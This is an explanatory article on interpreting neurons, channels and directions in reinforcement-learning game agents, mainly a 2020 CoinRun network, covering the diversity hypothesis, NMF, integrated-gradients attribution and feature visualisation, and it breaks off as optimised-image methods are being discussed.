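# Interpreting individual neurons in reinforcement learning game agents

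## Game-playing agents and what their neurons compute

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts in an environment, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. Games suit this method because the score can serve as a reward and the network can practise endlessly. The trained network may play very well even though nobody, including the people who trained it, can explain how. Researchers who study individual neurons try to explain this piece by piece. They pick a neuron, find what in the game activates it, and then test how its activity affects the network's play.

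Most of the ideas are easiest to see in one network that researchers trained in 2020 to play the game CoinRun, specifically so they could study the network's internals.

### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well a trained agent plays levels it has never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, and chasms with lava at the bottom, all of which kill the character. There are also harmless boxes that the character can walk past or land on. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

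The game program builds every level from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are about four billion seeds, so an agent can meet a new level in practically every attempt. This affects what the network learns, because recognising a buzzsaw helps in a new level and memorising a route does not. When Cobbe and colleagues trained one type of network on only 100 levels, it solved 99% of those and 67% of new ones. With unlimited training levels, the same type of network solved 98% of new ones.

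At each time step the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character. The agent needs to know its speed to time a jump, but a still image cannot show speed, so the designers painted two small squares in the top left corner. The shade of the left square gives the horizontal velocity, from black (full speed left) to white (full speed right), and the right square gives the vertical velocity, from black (full speed down) to white (full speed up). Giving the agent several frames at once, or a network with memory, would also have worked, but the agent learned fastest with the painted squares.

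*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) included a second version of CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of 16 games that share one set of 15 actions. The Procgen version lacks the velocity squares. The two versions look much alike to a person, so a researcher could easily train a network on one and then study it on the other without noticing that its inputs have changed.

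### Reward, value and policy

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, sets out the standard vocabulary. At every step the agent gets an observation, takes an action and receives a reward. The sum of the rewards over time is the return, and training aims to make the expected return as large as possible. Usually later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below one:

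$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In CoinRun this sum collapses, because only the coin pays. Count the coin as 1, and an attempt that reaches it after $T$ steps has a return of $\gamma^T$, while an attempt that ends in lava has a return of 0. The 2020 network used $\gamma = 0.999$. A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 50 steps is then worth about 0.95, and one 500 steps away about 0.61. (Those are roughly the shortest and longest times that a level takes an optimal agent.)

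The network has two kinds of output. The *value function* estimates the discounted future reward from the current state, which in CoinRun amounts to a time-discounted probability of getting the coin. The *policy* assigns a probability to each available action. The agent, meaning the trained network together with its rule for picking actions, randomly samples its next action from those probabilities. It can therefore make different moves after identical observations, and some deaths in CoinRun are partly bad luck.

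Networks with both outputs are called actor-critic networks. The 2020 network was trained with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between letting the agent play and adjusting the weights on the data from that play. It makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the value estimate, and less probable if it turned out worse. After training, the agent draws its moves from the policy alone, but the network still computes both outputs from the same earlier layers.

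### One observation on its way through the network

After training for about 2 billion time steps on the original version of CoinRun, the 2020 network failed about 1 level in 200. It has no memory, so its behavior at each step depends only on one image.

That image enters as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. The first convolutional layer has 16 filters, each of which is a small block of weights, 7 pixels square, that slides across the image. At every position the filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. In symbols, filter $k$ at position $(x,y)$ yields

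$$a_{x,y,k} = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{i,j,c} w_{i,j,c,k}\; p_{x+i,\,y+j,\,c}\Big)$$

where $p$ stands for the pixel values and $c$ runs over the three colours. The number $a_{x,y,k}$ is an *activation*. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a study of an image classifier, explains activations as numbers for how much each neuron fired, and "fire" means no more than that: the number is above zero.

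Four more convolutional layers follow, each with 32 filters. They work the same way, except that their 5-by-5 filters slide over the previous layer's output instead of over pixels. After every convolutional layer except the second, a pooling step merges each two-by-two block of activations into one number, which halves the width and height of the grid. The next two layers are dense, with 256 and 512 neurons. Each neuron in them combines all the numbers from the previous layer and no longer corresponds to a particular place on the screen. The last layer has ten outputs. One is the value function, and a formula turns the other nine into probabilities, which make up the policy.

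The agent has nine actions, which is more than the game needs. Six are movements (left, right, down, up and the two upward diagonals). The other three do nothing, and two of those are included only because other games use them.

Activations in the third convolutional layer respond to recognisable objects. With the usual padding at the borders, the layer outputs a 32 by 32 grid of activations for each of its 32 filters, or 32,768 activations in all.

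- A *neuron* is one filter at one position, and gives one activation per observation. A neuron in this layer depends on a patch of about 24 by 24 pixels, its receptive field.
- A *channel* is one filter at all positions, and gives a whole grid of activations.
- A *direction* is a weighted combination of channels, $\sum_k v_k\, a_{x,y,k}$, with the same weights $v_k$ at every position.

*Feature Visualization*, an article on pictures that show what parts of a network respond to, writes a neuron as layer[x,y,z] and a channel as layer[:,:,z]. A single channel is also a direction, the one that puts all the weight on that channel. In the 2020 network, the interesting directions lay close to single channels, so "coin channel" and "coin direction" mean nearly the same thing there. This may not be true of other networks. "Unit" can refer to a neuron, a channel or a direction, depending on which is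 being studied.

People often say "neuron" when they mean a channel, which is usually harmless. All neurons in a channel share the same weights, so the same pattern of pixels excites them equally wherever it appears, except near the edges of the image. But different things appear in different parts of the screen. In the 2020 network, the direction that responds to coins also responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when that square is white. The square is in the top left corner and is white when the character runs right at full speed, so the direction's neurons respond to full-speed running there and to coins elsewhere.

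### What the claim "this is a coin neuron" contains

The phrase "what their neurons compute" covers two questions that need separate evidence. One is what makes a neuron fire, and the other is how its firing affects the value function and the policy.

At one moment in the 2020 network's play, the coin feature was triggered falsely and affected the value function. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to appear next to a wall, and the network treated it as a coin. The value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step and then fell back, too briefly to affect the agent's behavior.

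Showing that coins are what triggers a unit requires evidence that it fires when a coin is present and that it does not fire when there is none. If the observations that excite the unit most all contain coins, that shows only that *very strong firing* goes with coins. They would all contain coins even if the unit fired at just one coin in ten, such as those touching a wall of a certain colour, or if it also fired weakly at a hundred other things.

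This is a practical difficulty even for units that researchers have examined with great care. *Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata and colleagues, is about a family of neurons in an image classifier, and mostly about one neuron that appears to detect curves of a particular orientation. When the neuron fires strongly, the image reliably contains such a curve. But strong firing is so rare that the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images they classed as curves. They attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves, which is plausible, but they could not give a meaningful figure for how many curves the neuron misses. They treat it as a separate question whether the neuron responds to curves themselves or to something that tends to accompany them, and as another whether it has any other function.

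We can know what activates a neuron without knowing what it affects, and its effect on the agent's value estimate can differ from its effect on the agent's actions. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights, so that only the later layers learned. One of them, a Pong agent, played at expert level with just 3 of the 64 neurons in its first dense layer active. Two of the three differed clearly in activation depending on which action the agent took. The third hardly differed, but its activation correlated with the value estimate (0.52), and Norton calls it a value encoder. When Norton set that neuron to zero, the agent's score fell from +19.4 to +7.4.

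That result is odd for a neuron that only represents value, since the agent does not use the value estimate to choose its moves. Norton explains it by saying that policy and value share the same three neurons. That is true, but it means the policy also depends on the "value" neuron, which the label hides. One of the two "action" neurons correlates with value almost exactly as strongly (0.51) as the "value" neuron does. And a neuron whose activation alone doesn't distinguish up from down may still be needed in combination with the other two. This is a single agent of an unusual kind, so the case matters little by itself, but inferring a neuron's function from what its activation correlates with is a common mistake.

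Some researchers think the field has focused too much on what triggers neurons. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, argues that much earlier work on mazes, Othello and chess identifies what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it has learned. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) goes somewhat beyond representation. It describes channels that track the location of the goal, a piece of cheese, and how the agent behaves when those channels receive activations computed in a different maze.

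### How game agents differ from image classifiers

Many of the methods for studying single neurons come from work on image classifiers, such as the one in which curve detectors were found. Those classifiers learn from a fixed collection of photographs, whereas a game agent's training data comes from its own play. The observations that researchers collect afterwards usually come from the agent's play too. If an agent completes 199 out of 200 levels, few of those observations will show it about to land on a buzzsaw. A neuron that matters only in such situations could therefore appear inactive in an ordinary sample.

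The layout of game screens is also far more rigid than that of photographs. In CoinRun, the character is always in the middle and the velocity squares are always in the corner. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, because the coin is at the end of the level and the agent would have to run past it first. Half of the neurons in a coin channel are therefore never exposed to a coin in normal play, and how they would respond to one is unknown until someone tests it.

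Game agents have a large advantage for testing what a unit detects, because the program that runs the game holds the exact position of every object. A researcher can have it label a hundred thousand observations as "coin in view" or "no coin in view" and count how often the unit fires in each group. For the curve study, Cammarata labelled over 800 photographs by hand, and found after hundreds of them that he could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. A researcher can also change the game to separate explanations that fit normal play equally well. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end of the level, where there is also a long wall, so a unit that responded to the wall could pass for a coin detector on any amount of normal play. If the researcher moved the coin to the middle of the level or deleted it, a wall detector would still fire at the end of the level, and a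 coin detector would not.

Finally, the value function estimates at every time step how well things are going, and a classifier has no equivalent output. Sudden changes in this estimate are a good guide to where to look. A search of the 2020 network's play for steps that had turned out much better or worse than the value function predicted led to the discovery of the false coin. It also revealed a drop in the estimate from 94% to 85% for one step, which occurred because the character, in grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, had set off the network's buzzsaw detector.

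## Choosing the agent, layer and unit to study

The 2020 CoinRun network is easier to interpret than most game-playing networks, partly because the researchers who trained it tried to make it so. They trained it on a practically endless supply of levels, simplified its architecture, and studied only a few directions in one layer. Anyone who studies another agent faces the same choices before looking at individual neurons, and a poor choice may leave nothing interpretable to find.

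### Agents trained on varied levels

The researchers suspected that they could interpret the network's units only because it had trained on so many different levels. They generalised this into the *diversity hypothesis*: a network tends to develop interpretable features if and only if its training data are varied enough.

The argument for the "only if" half is that training on only a few levels does not favour a general coin detector over a memorised route. The researchers did not mean the "if" half strictly. However much a feature varies, training won't push the network to represent it unless it also matters for the task. They guessed that a lack of variety is usually what limits generalisation, so adding variety usually works in practice.

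The hypothesis applies separately at each level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the layout of its objects, but it uses a small set of images and its rules never change. We should therefore expect units for objects to be more readable than units for small visual patterns or whole situations. The researchers noticed this pattern before they came up with the hypothesis, so it doesn't count as a test.

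The test used new networks trained on seven different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two networks for each number. Two researchers independently scored the interpretability of 8 directions from each network, without being shown how many levels it was trained on. A direction scored well if it consistently responded to the same objects and its effect on the value function made sense. For each number of levels, the table gives the two networks' average completion rate on unseen levels, and the average and range of the four interpretability scores (one from each researcher for each network).

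| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Average interpretability score | Range of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 3.75–52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6.25–22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 23.75–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 53.75–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96.25% |

The networks trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of them. In one such network, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent advanced, which suggests the network had memorised how many steps remained. The features it used for this responded to irrelevant background objects.

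The overall trend is large, but the details fit the hypothesis less neatly. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, completion of unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points, but interpretability did not rise. The scorers also disagreed a lot. At 100 levels, one researcher gave a network 52.5% and the other gave it 8.75%.

The researchers acknowledged that the scoring was subjective and noisy, and that the scorers could sometimes guess the number of levels because a smooth value curve is a sign of memorisation. They also acknowledged selection bias, because they stopped scoring when they thought the trend had become clear. They called the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

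Some of the trend may also come from the scoring rule, which reflects what the researchers counted as interpretable. A network that has memorised a level might use a background object as a landmark for how far away the coin is. A direction that responds to this landmark would score badly, even though someone who knew the level could understand it.

### Later evidence on the diversity hypothesis

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) suggest a possible mechanism in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. They trained very small networks to compress each input into two numbers and then reconstruct it. The inputs had 10,000 possible features, nearly all of them zero in any one input. With few training examples, the network represented each example as its own direction, and the directions were spaced like the corners of a polygon. With many examples, it represented five of the features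 as directions instead and largely ignored the rest. Adam Jermyn replicated the work and found that the switch to features happened once each feature appeared roughly 10 times in the training set.

If game agents behave similarly, a network trained on 100 levels might have directions for particular levels or moments instead of the directions for coins we hope to find. Jermyn's threshold clearly does not carry over, though, because 100 CoinRun levels should contain far more than ten buzzsaws and still weren't enough.

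Other results are less favourable. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, studied networks trained to predict CoinRun's reward instead of playing the game. The networks had low test error but did not adequately represent the relevant features, and they badly mispredicted the reward on inputs unlike those in training. Good performance on held-out data therefore does not guarantee readable features, at least on a task this narrow. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compared agents trained with and without random changes to the appearance of a simulated environment. The random changes made the agents' internal representations more robust but also more entangled, which fits poorly with the idea that generalisation brings interpretability.

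More data did not help with image classifiers either. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a unit, and asked which of two new images activates it more. Over 1,900 participants gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks with larger training sets, which ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. But a million photographs are already very diverse, and the CoinRun scores also stopped rising after 30,000 levels, so this result is only weak evidence about what happens when data are scarce.

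The "only if" half has a possible counterexample in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026), which studies networks that learn to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. These games have fixed scenes, but simple linear formulas could recover the positions of objects from the networks' activations. I would not give this much weight, since the networks predict the game instead of playing it, and the ball's constantly changing position may be diverse enough even in a fixed scene.

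Two studies each address one step of the argument. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) trained agents on 1 to 10,000 levels of several games, including Capture the Flag, and found that the gap between performance on training levels and on new levels shrank as the number of training levels grew. This supports the step from diversity to generalisation, but the study did not examine interpretability. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, trained agents on the full range of levels in four Procgen games, with an added component that sorts game states into eight groups. Fifteen human evaluators mostly agreed that the groups they viewed corresponded to recognisable skills. However, the study did not compare these agents with agents trained on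 fewer levels, and the evaluators judged groups of states rather than individual units.

None of these studies varies the number of training levels and then scores an agent's units, so the CoinRun experiment remains the most direct evidence. Repeating it would take fairly little effort because the weights of the networks trained on different numbers of levels are public. The scoring could follow the method of Zimmermann and colleagues, with participants who don't know the hypothesis. In the meantime, it is sensible to pick an agent trained on many levels and check that it completes levels it was not trained on, since an agent that fails has probably memorised a good deal.

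### Why the third convolutional layer was readable

The 2020 network has five convolutional layers, labeled 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a. The researchers found interpretable features much more easily in 2b than in the other layers.

One reason is the size of the neurons' receptive fields, which we can work out layer by layer. Let $r$ be the width of a receptive field in pixels, and let $j$ be the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring neurons' receptive fields. For a single pixel, both equal 1. A convolutional or pooling layer whose window is $k$ wide and moves $s$ positions at a time changes them to

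$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (k-1)\,j, \qquad j_{\text{new}} = s\,j.$$

This calculation assumes that the convolutions move one position at a time ($s=1$). Layer 1a has 7-pixel filters, so $r = 1 + 6 = 7$. The next pooling step has $k=2$ and $s=2$, which gives $r = 8$ and $j = 2$. Layer 2a has filters of width 5, so $r = 8 + 4 \times 2 = 16$. Layer 2b adds another $4 \times 2$, which brings the receptive field to 24 by 24 pixels. The same calculation applies to the remaining layers.

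| Layer | Filter width | Distance between neighbouring neurons | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 7 | 1 pixel | 7 × 7 |
| 2a | 5 | 2 pixels | 16 × 16 |
| 2b | 5 | 2 pixels | 24 × 24 |
| 3a | 5 | 4 pixels | 42 × 42 |
| 4a | 5 | 8 pixels | 78 × 78 |

The image is only 64 by 64 pixels. A neuron in layer 2b depends on about a seventh of it, enough to contain an object and some of its surroundings, while a neuron near the middle of layer 4a can depend on the whole image.

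This fits what the researchers found. Early features seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colours, which are enough to pick out the game's few visual patterns. Late features seemed to involve mixtures of combinations of objects, which are hard to decipher. But size cannot fully explain this, because the 16-pixel patches of layer 2a are not that much smaller. Under the diversity hypothesis, it would also matter that objects are what CoinRun randomises.

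The other reason is that the researchers designed the network to be interpretable. They started from IMPALA, a common architecture for game agents, and cut its convolutional layers from 12 to 5 while adding dense layers. They think this change helped the most. The object detectors had been spread over several layers, mixed with less interpretable features, but in the network with 5 convolutional layers they were concentrated in layer 2b. The researchers also removed the residual connections, which carry information around a layer instead of through it, so everything the later layers receive about the image passes through 2b.

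Most agents don't have this convenient structure. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied an agent with 15 convolutional layers that solves mazes by moving a mouse to a piece of cheese. In the first layer, activations appeared almost exclusively at walls, paths and corners. In the next group of layers, some channels were most active slightly below the mouse, but none responded specifically to the cheese. In later layers, the activations became increasingly hard to interpret by eye.

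A network may compute a feature in one layer even if it is missing from another. Trim and Grayston consider two explanations for the lack of a cheese feature in those early layers. The agent may ignore the cheese, since it tends to head for the top right corner whether or not the cheese is there, or the network may only identify the cheese in deeper layers. The second explanation would fit the cheese-tracking channels that *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* describes.

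An agent may also not need a layer that is easy to interpret. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) reports ablation experiments in which a maze agent could still solve mazes without an entire layer, although it took more steps on average. Someone could correctly describe every unit in such a layer and still explain little of how the agent reaches the goal.

### From channels to directions

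Layer 2b has 32 channels, few enough to inspect one at a time. But the network might spread a feature over several channels, so that no single channel shows it clearly. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) is a way to find a small number of directions that together account for most of the layer's activity.

The first step is to collect a few thousand observations from play, spaced apart so that they vary, and run them through the network. The activations then go into a table $A$ with one row for every position in every observation and one column for every channel. With 2,000 observations, a 32 by 32 grid and 32 channels, the table has about 2 million rows.

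NMF then approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones,

$$A \approx W H,$$

where no entry of $W$ or $H$ is negative. Each row of $H$ is a direction, meaning a list of 32 channel weights. Each row of $W$ gives the amounts of these directions at one position in one observation. The researcher chooses the number of directions, and an algorithm adjusts the entries to make the approximation as close as possible.

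Here is a made-up example with four positions, three channels and two directions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 8 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 4 & 1 & 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that the first two positions are at coins, the third is at a buzzsaw, and the fourth has one of each nearby. Channels 1 and 2 always fire in the ratio 4 to 1, so NMF combines them into one direction, $(4, 1, 0)$. Channel 3 fires independently and gets a direction to itself. The last row is then one part of the first direction plus two parts of the second. Because negative amounts are not allowed, directions can only add up and never cancel, and so each tends to correspond to something that is present in the image. (NMF knows nothing about coins or buzzsaws, of course. A person has to work out what the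 directions mean.)

The second direction, $(0, 0, 3)$, is *one-hot*, meaning all its weight is on one channel, so studying it is the same as studying channel 3. The first is nearly one-hot. Scaled to length 1, it is about $(0.97, 0.24, 0)$, so the positions that activate it most will mostly be the same as channel 1's. Since the real directions in the 2020 network were also close to one-hot, NMF mainly helped to choose which of the 32 channels to study.

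NMF is informative only if it uses fewer directions than there are channels. With an equal number, it can reproduce the table perfectly by giving each channel its own direction. The table also doesn't record where in the image each row came from, so NMF cannot separate a channel's response to coins from its response to the velocity square, even though the two responses occur in different parts of the screen.

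Single channels were also good units in at least one other agent. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used the F1 score to measure how well different kinds of unit matched an agent's actions. This score combines the share of a unit's activations that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. Individual channels scored 5.9% higher on average than the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a more elaborate tool for separating mixed responses. They also did about as well as linear probes, which can use any weighted combination of the channels. If the action features had been spread across several channels, the probes should have done clearly better.

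### Measuring how much a unit matters

A channel can fire often and have no effect on the rest of the network. To find units that affect the network's output, the CoinRun researchers used *attribution*, which divides one of the network's outputs among the activations that contributed to it. They mainly applied it to the value function.

We split the network at layer 2b. Let $A(x)$ now stand for the layer's activations on observation $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network's computation of the value estimate, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The simplest attribution multiplies each activation $a_i$ by the slope $\partial F / \partial a_i$, which measures how much the value estimate would change if that activation changed slightly.

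This goes wrong when the slope varies. Suppose the output is $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with the activation $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $a = 2$ the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero, even though the activation has raised the output from 0 to 1.

The method of *integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the slope over the entire way up from zero. Scale all the activations in the layer by a number $\alpha$ that grows from 0 to 1. By the chain rule,

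$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\alpha a) = \sum_i a_i \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$F(a) - F(0) = \sum_i \underbrace{a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha}_{\text{attribution to } a_i}.$$

With $a = A(x)$, the left side is $V(x) - F(0)$, so the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the value estimate and the estimate the network would give if every activation in the layer were zero. In the small example above, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the correct value. The researchers approximated the integral with ten values of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 1, so their sum was only approximate.

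A positive attribution marks something that raises the agent's value estimate, such as a coin coming into view, and a negative one marks something that lowers it. Both are relative to the all-zero baseline the researchers chose. They found it reasonable because $F(0)$ was of the same order as the average value estimate, but the network probably never produces a layer of zeros in ordinary play, and another baseline would give different attributions.

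A unit's attribution can also differ from the effect of removing that unit. Suppose two activations matter only together, as in $F(a_1, a_2) = a_1 a_2$, and both equal 1. Integrated gradients attributes one half to each, but setting either one to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0.

### Choosing units by attribution

The researchers got better results by applying NMF to attributions instead of activations. They computed the value attribution for every channel at every position in a few thousand observations and arranged the numbers in a table as before. Attributions can be negative, which NMF doesn't allow, so they separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them. A row $(3, -1)$, for example, becomes two rows, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

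Applying NMF to attributions rather than activations tends to select more relevant units, because a channel has large attributions only if it fires *and* the value estimate responds to it. A channel that fires at every platform edge has many large entries in the activation table, so NMF will assign a direction to it. If the value estimate hardly depends on platform edges, the same channel has only small entries in the attribution table. With only four directions, NMF on attributions produced one each for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The researchers also obtained sixteen directions from activations, and the first four responded mostly to walls, platform ends and the edge of the screen.

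However, these units matter for the value function, and not necessarily for the policy. Choosing units this way could miss one that helps to time jumps but barely affects the value estimate. Integrated gradients works for any network output, so someone who wants to explain the agent's moves can apply it to the policy's outputs instead.

The CoinRun attributions were unusually concentrated. In one observation, analysed with four directions, ten of the roughly 4,000 combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. The researchers thought this might be because the network recognises objects from a few telltale pixels. They blurred the attributions slightly in their displays to make them easier to see.

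More worryingly, some attributions had the wrong sign. In the same observation, the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. The researchers' best guess was collinearity, which occurs when two things nearly always appear together. They gave the example of the coin and the long wall at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Any pair that adds up to 2% works equally well in training, so training does not determine which one the network learns. A negative attribution for the wall would therefore not mean that walls are bad for the agent.

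An agent's behavior can also depend on something that usually appears near the goal. In Ninja, another Procgen game, the goal is a mushroom at the far right of the level, near a wall. Zhang and colleagues describe an episode in which no mushroom appeared and the agent went back and forth on the last ledge for a long time. Its states during this time belonged to the group that normally goes with approaching the mushroom. They concluded that the wall, not the mushroom, triggered this behavior.

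Attribution was least reliable in unusual moments. When the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw, most directions had large positive and negative attributions at once, and the researchers had no good explanation. In such cases, a significant part of the attribution also lay outside the directions that NMF had found. NMF weights every observation equally, so a few strange ones have little influence on which directions it finds. The researchers displayed the leftover attribution as an extra "residual" feature so that it would be visible.

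## Forming a hypothesis from images that excite the unit

After choosing a unit, we form a first guess about what it responds to by looking at images that activate it strongly, called *feature visualisations*. Researchers can take these images from the agent's own play, build them from random noise, or generate them with a second network that has learned what the game looks like. In game agents, images from real play have been by far the most useful.

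### Dataset examples

A *dataset example* is a real observation that activates the unit strongly. The CoinRun researchers collected theirs roughly as follows.

1. Let the agent play, and save a few thousand observations spaced well apart.
2. Run them through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
3. Rank all combinations of observation and position by activation.
4. Go down the ranking and keep the strongest, but accept only a limited number from any one position.
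5. Cut out the patch of the image around each position that was kept, and look for what the patches have in common.

Without the limit on positions, a unit that responds to something that never moves, such as a velocity square, might yield twenty pictures of the same corner.

The patch should be as large as the receptive field, or it may leave out what excited the unit. In layer 2b of the 2020 network, with the usual padding, the neuron in column $i$ of the grid (counting from 0) depends on pixel columns $2i-11$ to $2i+12$, and the same formula gives the rows. The neuron in column 20 and row 10 therefore needs a patch from columns 29 to 52 and rows 9 to 32. For the 624 of 1,024 neurons in each channel that are near the border, part of this patch lies outside the image, so it isn't surprising that some units respond to the edge of the screen.

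The researchers did this for 16 directions that NMF had found in the activations of layer 2b, and wrote the labels by hand. The table groups the labels by subject.

| Subject | Labels |
|---|---|
| Walls and steps | Short left-facing wall; Long left-facing wall; Step |
| Ends of platforms | Left end of platform (two directions); Right end of platform (two directions) |
| Boxes | Left edge of box; Top left corner of box |
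| Coins, hazards and characters | Coin; Buzzsaw obstacle; Agent or enemy moving right |
| Screen edges and velocity | Velocity info or left edge of screen; Top/right edge of screen |
| Left open | Buzzsaw obstacle or platform; Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen? |

Most of these labels are specific enough to be useful, but some directions are still hard to interpret. Two pairs of directions share a label, although NMF separated them, so they presumably differ in some way that was not obvious from the patches. No direction is labeled as enemies moving left, though one was when the researchers applied NMF to attributions. It is also unclear from the examples what two of the directions detect. Some labels join two features with "or". This is reasonable for the velocity squares and the left edge of the screen, which are close together, but a buzzsaw and a platform have no such obvious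 connection.

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar tool for agents that play Atari games. The researchers collected agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 games and released software for inspecting them. For a given filter, the software's patch finder ranks observations by the filter's strongest activation in each one and shows the image patch that produced that activation.

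Their best example comes from Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen. They first watched a video of all the network's activations next to the game, and noticed that the brightest neuron in the third convolutional layer followed the submarine. The patch finder then confirmed that the strongest activations fell on submarines. This is a good way to form a hypothesis, although looking at strong activations cannot reveal submarines that did not strongly activate the neuron.

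In some networks, the images at the bottom of the ranking are also worth checking. Layer 2b outputs no negative numbers, so its lowest activation, zero, only means that the unit is inactive. But activations in other agents can be negative. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the work on cheese channels in maze agents, reports that regions of strongly negative activation mark the places of interest in the maze, and that these activations become much more positive as the agent collects the objects there.

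### One screen position at a time

A list of dataset examples mixes patches from all over the screen, which can hide that a unit responds to different things in different places. The CoinRun researchers therefore made a second, *spatially-aware* version. For each position, they found the observation with the strongest activation there and placed its patch at that position in a composite picture. They limited how often the same observation could appear, and made patches transparent where the response was weak. The composite is laid out like a game screen and shows what excites the unit most in each part of it.

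For the coin direction, this picture contained coins on the right and white squares in the top left corner. The researchers learned from it that the direction also responds to the horizontal velocity square. They had labeled the direction simply "Coin" based on the plain list of patches.

Most of the left half of the picture was transparent because coins never appear there in normal play. A blank area can mean either that the unit is inactive there or that its trigger never appeared there, and the picture alone doesn't show which.

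Recording positions also helped Such and colleagues. One first-layer filter in a Seaquest agent always reached its maximum at the same point on the screen, whatever was happening in the game. They suggest that later layers may use it as an anchor to work out where other things are. A researcher who saw only the image patches might have guessed that the filter was responding to an object in them.

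### Optimised images

Dataset examples can only show things that happened to the agent. To get around this, a researcher can start from random noise and change the pixels until the unit fires strongly. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$, the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, a(x).$$

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the usual way to do this, which is *gradient ascent* on the input:

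$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The slope $\partial a / \partial x$ has one entry for each pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the activation. The step size $\eta$ is small. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. After many steps the process settles on an image where no small change would increase the activation, though a very different image might activate the unit more.

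While a first-layer neuron fires, the slope equals the filter's weights, so pixel values with positive weights rise to their maximum and those with negative weights fall to their minimum. The finished image is a crude but informative copy of the filter in extreme colours. In deeper layers, the slope depends on which earlier neurons are firing and changes at every step, so the process can drift towards patterns that never occur in the game. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) notes that extreme pixels and fine repeating patterns can produce high activations without resembling any real image.

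The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for unnatural images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for $R$ is *total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, still uses such penalties for image models.

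In the 2020 CoinRun network, the method worked only for the first layer. For neurons in layer 2b it produced featureless clouds of colour, although it gave detailed pictures for a classifier trained on photographs. The researchers then tried four kinds of fix.

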